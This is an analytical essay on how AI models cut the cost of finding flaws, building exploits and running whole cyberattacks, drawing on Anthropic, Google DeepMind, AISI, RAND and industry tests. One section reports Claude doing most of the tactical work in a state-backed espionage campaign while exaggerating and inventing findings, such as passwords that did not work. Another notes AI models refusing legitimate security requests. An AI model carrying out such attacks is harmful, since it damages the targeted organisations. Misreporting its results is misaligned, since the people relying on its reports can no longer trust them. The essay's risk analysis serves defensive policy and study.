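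Suppose an attack earns 20 cents per user and a human needs $1,000 worth of time to find a serious flaw (both figures are invented). With a human searching, the attack breaks even at 5,000 users. With AI, at $90 per serious flaw, it breaks even at 450, so many of the extensions in the test become worth attacking. But the attacker also has to sort the real flaws from the false reports, and there were 18 reports for every serious flaw. If each report takes 15 minutes to check at $60 an hour, checking adds $270 per serious flaw and raises the break-even point to 1,800 users, more than any of these extensions had. In this example, the price of the model matters less than whether a person has to check the reports.

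Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliable models are still useful to criminals, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. That is true when a failed attempt creates no extra work or expense. In their test, nearly two-thirds of the model's reports were false, and they had to check the reports themselves because the model could not yet build exploits to show that the flaws were real.

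Language models can also raise the profit per victim. Criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, treat all victims alike because they have no time to study each one. A language model could read the files and look for what the victim would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. Cheap models found about twice as many passwords as a standard search tool, for $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. The extra spending would pay off if a stolen password were worth more than about 40 cents. Finding material for blackmail took a better model and would have cost several thousand dollars for the whole collection. The researchers expected such costs to keep falling, since a later small model had beaten the original GPT-4 at the password task for a hundredth of the price.

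The researchers reported the flaws to the extensions' developers, but only one replied and fixed the flaw. If small projects become worth attacking, many will have nobody to respond.

### Under $50 or under $20,000

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not good at finding new flaws in popular software. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found new flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what it cost to find one of them, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs in a search that cost under $20,000 in total.

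The smaller figure is the cost of one attempt, not the cost per success, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues say it "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have known before the search which of the thousand runs would succeed, so someone who set out to find a flaw this serious in OpenBSD should have expected to pay for all of them, about 400 times the smaller figure.

The $20,000 also bought several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in total, the average cost was at most $500 per finding. The right figure depends on what the searcher needs. OpenBSD's developers want to fix every flaw, so $500 per finding is a reasonable measure for them. For an attacker who can use only the most serious flaw, the relevant cost is close to $20,000. The most serious flaw found in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, but an attacker who wanted to get into the machine and read its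 files might have spent the $20,000 without finding anything useful.

Several hundred runs of the model on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and revealed several important flaws, including a 16-year-old one that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues think would be hard to exploit. In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could reach remotely but failed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did build exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it.

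Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in building exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. If the number of attempts was about the same, the cost per working exploit would fall about 90-fold at the same cost per attempt, and about 18-fold even if each attempt cost five times as much. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Experienced testers said that some of the exploits it wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

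### The cost of checking reports

Neither the $50 nor the $20,000 includes the cost of having people check the results. Anthropic hired security contractors to examine each report before sending it to the software's developers, so that volunteers would not receive large numbers of mistaken or trivial reports. In 198 reports they reviewed, the contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time, and were within one level of the model's rating 98% of the time.

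Carlini, Cheng and colleagues do not give the contractors' fees. If a review takes four hours at $150 an hour (invented figures), it costs $600. Reviewing 40 findings would then cost $24,000, more than the search itself. Anthropic estimated that it had more than a thousand critical flaws still to report, and reviewing them at that rate would cost over $600,000. The company says it may eventually have to relax its requirement for human review.

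Attackers can skip most of this expense. For the type of flaw that Anthropic mainly looked for, in which a program misuses its memory, an automatic tool can confirm whether the error is real. All 112 such flaws that Anthropic reported in Firefox, using the tool with Opus 4.6, were genuine. An attacker can then test an exploit by running it on their own machine. Defenders must also judge which flaws are urgent, write the repairs and get users to install them. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Automatic checks also work less well for errors of logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, because the program doesn't crash and only someone who knows what it was meant to do can recognize the error.

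### Exploits and hacking challenges for under $200

Costs were much lower in several other tests than in the OpenBSD search. In most of those tests, the agent started from a known flaw or a deliberately vulnerable target.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan asked Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to build exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He set six tasks with different goals and defences, and the agents produced more than 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 completed all six tasks and Opus 4.5 completed four. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents at once and puts the true cost at close to $150. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the flaw, which an AI agent had done in an earlier search. QuickJS is also far simpler than the equivalent parts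 of Chrome and Firefox, with no more than a tenth of their code.

Heelan concludes that the number of tokens an attacker can buy will soon limit exploit development more than the number of hackers the attacker employs. He thinks this holds for tasks that an agent can attempt repeatedly in private, with an automatic test for success. Building an exploit meets both conditions, but moving through somebody else's network may not, since one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the attack. He urges AI companies to report how many tokens they spent on a difficult real target and how many exploits they got, even if they got none. Publishing the failed searches along with the successful ones would avoid the problem of hindsight.

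RAND tested what someone without expertise can do. In an earlier study, volunteers had up to eight hours to solve hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. They generally struggled, and the researchers found no statistically significant improvement from using the chatbots. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Using the publicly available Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The user gave simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking and stepped in when a process got stuck.

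That result shows that attackers need much less skill than before, but not how much of the change is due to better models, because the retest also replaced a chatbot that gives advice with an agent that does the work. The targets were passive, with nobody watching for intruders. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which made its attack faster and cheaper. Sperisen and colleagues think that such challenges are becoming too easy to be informative, and that future tests will need active defenders, which will make them much more expensive.

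Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reported in Fortune on a cost comparison from the security companies Wiz and Irregular. In that comparison, AI agents did for under $50 what would typically cost close to $100,000 if companies paid human researchers to find the flaws.

The lower figure is reasonably sound for this test. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident. Three models from 2025 each solved the same nine. Including failed attempts, six of the nine cost under $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10, so solving all nine once cost at most $36. Irregular notes that this excludes the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to work with it.

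The $100,000 is harder to defend. Irregular lists the bounties companies paid for eight of the original flaws. They add up to $92,300, which is probably the source of Goldman's figure. That total includes $12,000 for the one challenge the AI failed. The size of a bounty also depends on how much the flaw could have hurt the company, so it may be far more or far less than the cost of the researcher's time. And the researcher had to choose a real company and look for a flaw that might not exist, while the AI agents knew each website had one. An experienced tester solved all ten challenges before the models tried them, and that tester's hours would have made a fairer comparison. If each challenge had taken a day at $1,000 (invented figures), the ratio would be closer to 200 to one.

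The agents did worse with less direction. When Irregular pointed them at the whole domain instead of one website at a time, they solved fewer challenges and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The companies also had an agent investigate a real break-in at one of Wiz's customers. It worked for about an hour without finding how the attacker had got in, while a human investigator who started with a wider search found the entry point in about five minutes.

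Wiz and Irregular both have an interest in the result. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and its version of the study, *AI Agents vs Humans*, ends with an offer of a product demonstration. Irregular works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it tested. Wiz and Irregular did publish the failures and costs that the "$50 against $100,000" comparison leaves out.

| Test | What the agents started with | Result | Computing cost |
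|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular and Wiz | Websites with one planted flaw each | 9 of 10 solved | At most $36 |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Vulnerable practice systems | All challenges solved | Under $20 |
| Heelan, hardest task | A flaw that an AI had already found | One exploit | About $150 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | Two flaws, with exploits | $3,476 |
| Carlini, Cheng and colleagues | The code of OpenBSD | Several dozen findings | Under $20,000 |

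The tests used different models and targets of different difficulty, so the results in the table are not directly comparable. But all the cheap results come from tasks in which somebody had already done most of the searching. An analyst who uses one of these figures to estimate the cost of a real attack has to add the cost of finding a vulnerable target.

### Small models and the cost of knowing where to look

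Within days of the Mythos announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same work. Fort founded AISLE, a competitor whose AI system finds and repairs software flaws. He took flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked it out fully, though that one was also small and open-weight.

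Critics replied that Fort had removed the difficult part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models knew which code to examine and had hints about what to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion of the test, compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding the needle in a haystack. Fort himself had described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve without help.

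The OpenBSD figures support the critics on cost. The successful run cost less than $50, and Anthropic spent the rest of its nearly $20,000 bill searching elsewhere. A model that could recognise the flaw for free, but only when shown the right code, would therefore have saved Anthropic at most $50. Xiao and colleagues also spent most of their money on contracts in which the agent found nothing.

Fort answers that cheap models can also search for the flaws. He argues that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to start. The price of tokens is no obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 10,000 pieces of code of 5,000 tokens each. At 11 cents per million tokens, the smallest model could read all of it for $5.50.

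False alarms are a bigger problem. Fort showed six models the FreeBSD code with the flaw repaired, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 trials they reported a flaw that was no longer there. If the smallest model raised false alarms on two-thirds of the 10,000 pieces, a person would have to check almost 6,700 reports. At ten minutes each and $60 an hour, that would cost about $67,000, more than three times the price of the OpenBSD search.

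Repaired code closely resembles flawed code, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower. One of the small models also got all three trials right, although three trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 60%. A stronger model could check the alarms. At $1 per report, checking all 6,700 would cost $6,700, and the whole search would cost less than Anthropic's. Fort's test doesn't show whether the small model would pick out the real flaw among 10,000 pieces of code without hints. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same unfamiliar program, the same budget and no hints, and count the confirmed flaws.

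The record of AISLE's own product is better evidence for Fort's view than the test with small models. According to Fort, the product has found more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 projects. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* adds that it found three more in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching there. In a comment on the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he complained that critics were confusing the small experiment with this record. The record suggests that a well-designed system can find new flaws without Mythos Preview. But the system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its success doesn't show that small models are enough. Fort also hasn't published what the searches cost, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's $20,000. Both companies had a commercial interest in their claims, since AISLE sells a rival to what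 Anthropic was offering and Anthropic had a new model to promote.

There is less disagreement about building exploits. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may have an advantage here, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that a second group of sceptics also left this possibility open. Both expect the gap to narrow. Kimi K3's poor results at exploiting flaws in Chrome are consistent with such an advantage.

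### Why Anthropic and OpenAI limited access

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under its Project Glasswing programme. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that the model's skill at developing exploits was a primary reason for limiting access. They were most worried that it could both exploit single flaws and combine the results into complete attacks.

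The cost figures help explain that choice, although Anthropic did not set a price at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. An attacker needs both a flaw and a working exploit. If cheaper models can already find many flaws, withholding a better flaw-finder does little to hinder attackers. Withholding a model that writes working exploits 181 times where the last one did so twice hinders them more, because exploits are harder to produce. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but fear that attackers could gain first if companies release such models carelessly. They wanted the developers of the most important software to start fixing it before similar models became widely available.

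Fort objects that this presents flaw-finding as something only a restricted model can do, which may discourage other organisations from using the tools they already have. RAND's retest suggests that the restriction also has limited benefits, because publicly available models could already guide a novice through the older challenges, and keeping Mythos Preview private does not protect systems whose owners have not installed patches for known flaws.

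OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a capability threshold in its safety policy. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a model at this level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That description does not mention cost, so a model that cost $5 million per exploit could qualify as well as one that cost $50, though far fewer attackers could afford to use the more expensive one.

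OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing, then made the model widely available with some abilities held back. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* adds that the public version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits. This is close to where the dispute over Mythos Preview suggests drawing the line, because it lets everyone use the model to find flaws but restricts exploit creation, where the strongest models have the clearest lead.

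The line is blurred because defenders also need exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at first thought that defences built into FreeBSD might make its flaw harmless, and found out they were wrong only when the model produced a working attack. A defender who can't run that test may put off fixing a dangerous flaw. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that AI models were refusing many legitimate requests from security staff. In August OpenAI responded by giving defenders it had vetted GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an earlier model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for these users. Defenders who pass the vetting face fewer restrictions, but a volunteer who maintains a small program alone may never apply.

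As with withholding weights, much of the benefit depends on the repairs that defenders make in the meantime. Anthropic promised Glasswing's participants up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and gave $4 million to organisations that work on the security of open-source software. The full $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches like the one of OpenBSD, at $20,000 each. If each search produced 40 findings, developers would have 200,000 reports to review. Large companies can pay their own staff to handle them, but volunteers maintain much of the other software, and the $4 million comes to only $20 for each of the 200,000 reports.

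## Google DeepMind's method for costing whole cyberattacks

An attacker who has found a flaw and built an exploit still has to pick a victim, get into its network, stay there unnoticed and take or destroy something of value. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes a way to track how AI changes the cost of the whole operation. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of food, rent and fuel every month, and the researchers want to do the same with a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks. They think the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could sharply cut the cost of steps that used to take a lot of time or rare skill.

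Google DeepMind's method has four stages. The analyst chooses representative attacks, finds the expensive steps in each, tests the AI model on those steps, and combines the results into a "cost differential score". A higher score means the model could do more to make attacks cheaper.

### Choosing the attacks and finding the expensive steps

To fill the basket, Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 instances of attackers trying to use AI, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, along with records of past break-ins. They chose seven types of attack that are common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

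- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a page that other people visit
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's developers don't know about

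The 12,000 instances show what attackers asked AI to do, but not what they achieved with it. Many of the published examples are modest, such as researching a known flaw or improving the wording of a fraudulent email. Part of the data comes from monitoring how known hacking groups used Google's Gemini models, and this monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models that attackers run privately.

For the second stage, ten of Google's security experts studied thirteen major attacks since 2010, such as the WannaCry ransomware attack and the data theft from the credit agency Equifax. They estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase of an attack without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

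| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malware and exploits | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
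| Command and control | Communicates secretly with the captured machines | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

The shares are more useful than the dollar amounts. The SolarWinds operation of 2020, in which spies hid malicious code in a software company's updates, accounts for most of the $525,000 average in the last row. Without it, the average falls to $16,500. The dollar amounts also assume Google salaries, which few attackers pay. If labour makes up most of the cost, lower wages would reduce the dollar amounts in every row but leave the shares about the same.

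All thirteen attacks succeeded, or at least got far enough to become well known. The experts estimated what it would cost to repeat each one, using a detailed description of what the attackers had done, so the figures leave out what other attackers spent on operations that failed.

### From test results to a score

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including both trivial ones but only one of the 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mostly helped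 attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google had expected this improvement and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete attack, but Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them.

These counts are a poor measure of cost because Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. At an invented price of $5 per attempt, a challenge that the model solves every time would add as much to the count as one that it solves once in 200 attempts, although the first costs $5 per success and the second costs $1,000.

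Rodriguez and colleagues list what should go into the cost differential score, including the time AI takes compared with a human, its success rate, the expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. But they give no formula for combining these and don't calculate a score for any model. The closest they come is a chart that marks the phases where AI might reduce costs. To turn a 40% success rate into a saving, an analyst would also need to know what the attempts cost, how long a human would take and how much checking the AI's work requires.

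Google used the approach in a safety decision about Gemini 3 Pro. Its staff went through more than ten major attacks with experts and estimated the cost of each phase and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates helped Google interpret the model's test results. It decided that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold, which Google defines by the additional harm a model could cause. Google's report doesn't state how large a cost reduction would cross that threshold, so outsiders can't check the decision against the cost estimates.

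### When one step becomes nearly free

An invented attack shows why the method prices each phase separately.

| Phase | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Building the tools | $120,000 | $2,000 |
| Getting in and staying hidden | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Taking the data | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $62,000 |

AI cuts the total cost of the attack by 69%. Building the tools has fallen from 60% of the total to 3%, so even a perfect tool-building model could save only another $2,000. Staying hidden costs the same as before, but its share of the total has grown from 15% to 48%. If better monitoring doubled the cost of staying hidden, the whole attack would cost 48% more, compared with 15% more without AI. Better monitoring is therefore a better investment than it was before.

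Combining several attacks into one score requires weights. Suppose the basket also contains a simple phishing attack, and AI cuts its cost by only 20%. With equal weights, the average fall in cost is about 44%. If phishing is nine times as common and the weights reflect that, the average is 25%. Rodriguez and colleagues weight attackers' techniques by how often they occur. This weighting suits an index of everyday crime, but it could hide a steep fall in the cost of a rare and catastrophic attack.

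Price indexes that use a fixed basket also fail to account for shoppers buying more of whatever has become cheaper. Attackers can likewise switch to the attacks that AI has made cheaper, so a fixed basket will understate how much AI saves them. Rodriguez and colleagues expect this adaptation and plan to keep updating the basket. But if the basket changes, one model's score in 2028 may not be comparable with another's in 2025.

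### Estimating damage instead of cost

Murray and colleagues use their formula for expected yearly damage to estimate how much extra damage the cheaper attacks cause, which even a perfect cost index would not measure. They started from the seven types of attack in the Google basket but found that some were not complete attacks. Phishing, for instance, is usually just a way to get into a system. They therefore built nine fuller scenarios, each combining a class of attacker from RAND's list with a target and a method. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

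To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into the steps it requires, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. They multiply the chances of the steps, and assume for each one that the step before succeeded:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

Small errors compound when the steps' probabilities are multiplied. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of success, the overall chance is 8%, but at 70% each it is 17%. An expert who overestimates each of these steps by ten points would therefore roughly double the estimate of expected damage.

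The starting values, for a world without useful AI, come from crime statistics, security companies and case studies. These data are weak because attackers rarely publish their failures or costs and victims often keep quiet. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two public tests, one of 40 hacking challenges and the other of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid bounties. They showed experts a task from one of the tests and asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step with AI that could do that task. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

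Each person had to make 50 such estimates for a single scenario. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five imaginary experts, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the simulated experts were as cautious in the other scenarios, the risk estimates for most of the nine scenarios are too low.

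The estimates showed that AI available in late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the risk appeared to fall. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. The apparent fall is therefore poor evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

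### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) directly measures how often AI can complete a whole attack, which neither method does. Its test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

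This kind of test matters because a model that can do separate tasks may not be able to carry out a complete attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well at writing code or analysing a network but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, but the failures it describes would make such tests overstate what a model can do in a real attack.

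AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens but did not publish what Mythos Preview's attempts cost. Assuming five times the $85 that AISI gave for the older Claude Opus 4.5, each attempt would cost $425. Three of ten attempts succeeded, so each completed attack would cost about $1,400. With so few attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65%, which puts the cost per completed attack between about $650 and $6,400.

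A human expert would need 20 hours, which would cost $5,000 at Google's rate of $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour. On these assumptions, AI made the attack about three and a half times cheaper, a much smaller saving than the ratios of hundreds or thousands reported in headlines for single tasks. A completed attack would cost about $600 at the best closed model's July 2026 success rate of seven in ten, assuming the same price per attempt.

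The test covers only part of an attack. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the cost of getting in. The network has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off security alerts. For these reasons, the AI Security Institute concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has access. The model also failed to complete an attack on a second simulated network, which included industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than on the industrial control systems.

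### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

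Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to steal. People also chose the targets and decided when Claude could use stolen passwords.

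Anthropic published no costs, but its estimate that people did only 10–20% of the work gives a rough idea of the possible saving. Suppose that, without AI, the campaign would have taken $1 million worth of hackers' time, and that five of the 30 attempted break-ins succeeded (both the $1 million and the five are invented). Labour would then have cost $200,000 per success. If people did only 10–20% of the work, it would have cost $20,000 to $40,000. The group also had to pay for computing and for building the system that gave Claude its tasks, and it had to check Claude's work, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

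The campaign fits Rodriguez and colleagues' argument that AI can remove much of the labour from several phases of an attack, but it fits their cost shares less well. Building malware and exploits was the largest expense in the famous attacks they studied, while this group mostly used free security-testing tools and put its development work into connecting them to Claude. An index based on the famous attacks would give a lot of weight to an expense that this group largely avoided.

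It also casts doubt on the fall in espionage risk that Murray and colleagues calculated. Their simulated experts expected difficulties like Claude's false findings, yet a state-sponsored group still gave Claude most of the work. One campaign can't show whether AI increases espionage on average, and a handful of break-ins among 30 targets is little evidence of how many the group would have managed without Claude.

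All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the hackers did with Claude. The hackers were well funded and professionally organised, so their campaign doesn't confirm Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now run similar attacks.

### Why a live network is different

A failed attempt on a private computer costs only the tokens used, but defenders who notice a failed attempt on their network may cancel the stolen passwords, fix the flaw and start looking for the intruder.

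This weakens an argument that the software company MindStudio makes about AISI's test. It argues that a 30% success rate is alarming because attackers can keep trying until an attempt works. In a simulation that resets after every failure, ten attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. On a live network, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

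p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p) and no failure ends the operation, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If half of failures end the operation (q = 50%), the chance of eventual success drops to 46%, and if every failure does, it is 30%. Spending more on tokens improves the attacker's chance only if it raises p or lowers q.

Trial and error is risky within a single attempt too. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of raising an alarm (another invented figure). A careful attacker who takes one action for each of 32 steps has a 72% chance of going unnoticed. An agent that tries four actions at each step takes 128 in total, which reduces its chance to 28%. In AISI's simulation, the two would do equally well. A made-up password is also a bigger problem on a live network, because trying it may expose the intruder.

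How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who will rob any company can try another after being noticed, so cheap attempts are still valuable, but a spy who needs one particular ministry's files may get only one chance.

Researchers have started to put defenders into simulations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network of 13 machines. Without a defender, it gained control of the network in about four hours and took over 11 machines. Against an AI defender, it still gained control, but it needed 12 hours and took over only six machines. In another set-up with a defender, it succeeded in under five hours and again took over 11 machines, so the defence barely slowed it. An earlier session without a defender ended after five hours with six machines taken over. With so few runs, the difference between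 11 machines and six could easily be chance.

If computing costs rise in proportion to time, the 12-hour attack cost about three times as much as the four-hour one. That alone would deter few attackers, since the computing costs so little. A defence that finds the intruder and ends the operation does far more than one that only slows it down. However, tests of this kind are hard to interpret because, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, the result depends on the defenders' skill. A model's success rate against one team may therefore not apply to another.

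### What defenders pay

Cheaper attacks also impose costs on organisations that attackers never breach. Suppose a break-in would cost a company $2 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $40,000 a year. A monitoring service that stops three-quarters of break-ins would reduce that loss by $30,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying at $50,000 a year.

If AI doubles the chance of a break-in to 4%, the expected loss rises to $80,000, and the service now prevents $60,000 of damage. The company buys it, bringing its total expected annual cost to $70,000, with $50,000 for monitoring and $20,000 in remaining losses. It is $30,000 a year worse off than before, although its expected damage from attacks has halved. Murray and colleagues' formula includes only the damage from successful attacks, so this change would count as an improvement.

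AI can also reduce defenders' costs. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a low-cost model for security work. Google's repair agent can call the model up to five times before producing a report, and Google says this made the agent competitive with much larger models on a test of hundreds of real flaws. The comparison uses the competitors' self-reported scores. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amounts of data from its ten-day investigation of the espionage campaign.

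*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that evaluators record whether a dangerous capability also strengthens the defence. For cyberattacks, that depends on who pays for the defence. A developer pays once to repair a flaw, and the repair protects everyone who installs it, but each organisation has to buy its own monitoring and have someone available to respond to the alarms. The AI Security Institute recommends starting with basic measures, such as installing updates promptly, restricting access and keeping good logs. The institute's simulated network was an easy target, so its results don't show how much these measures would raise an attacker's costs.

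## Biological and chemical weapons: laboratory, expertise and data

A cyberattack requires little besides computers and people, but a biological or chemical weapon also requires making a dangerous substance, storing it without ruining it and getting it to the victims. These are complementary costs, and AI mostly reduces them indirectly, by telling people what to do. The best-known figure nevertheless implies that biological weapons cost almost nothing.

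### A dollar per square kilometre

The figure compares the cost of attacking civilians with different weapons. *Biological weapons*, a fact sheet by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, puts the cost per square kilometre at $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear weapons, $600 for nerve gas and $1 for biological weapons. There is only weak evidence that these numbers came from a United Nations panel of experts in 1969, as writers often claim. The fact sheet attributes them only to "one analysis". Jewish Virtual Library's *Terrorism* takes the $600 for nerve gas from a 1987 book by Douglass and Livingstone, who cite an unnamed estimate from 1969.

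The United Nations did publish a report by 14 experts on these weapons in July 1969. Its chapter on economics doesn't contain the comparison, and much of it covers costs that a figure of $1 could not include. The experts estimated that a plant for filling munitions with nerve agent would cost about $150 million, roughly nine times as much in today's money. A country would also need research centres, test grounds and storage depots. Biological weapons need special storage and costly tests, and a squadron of bombers costs far more than the bombs it carries. The country would still have to pay for its ordinary army, because no state could rely on chemical or biological weapons alone.

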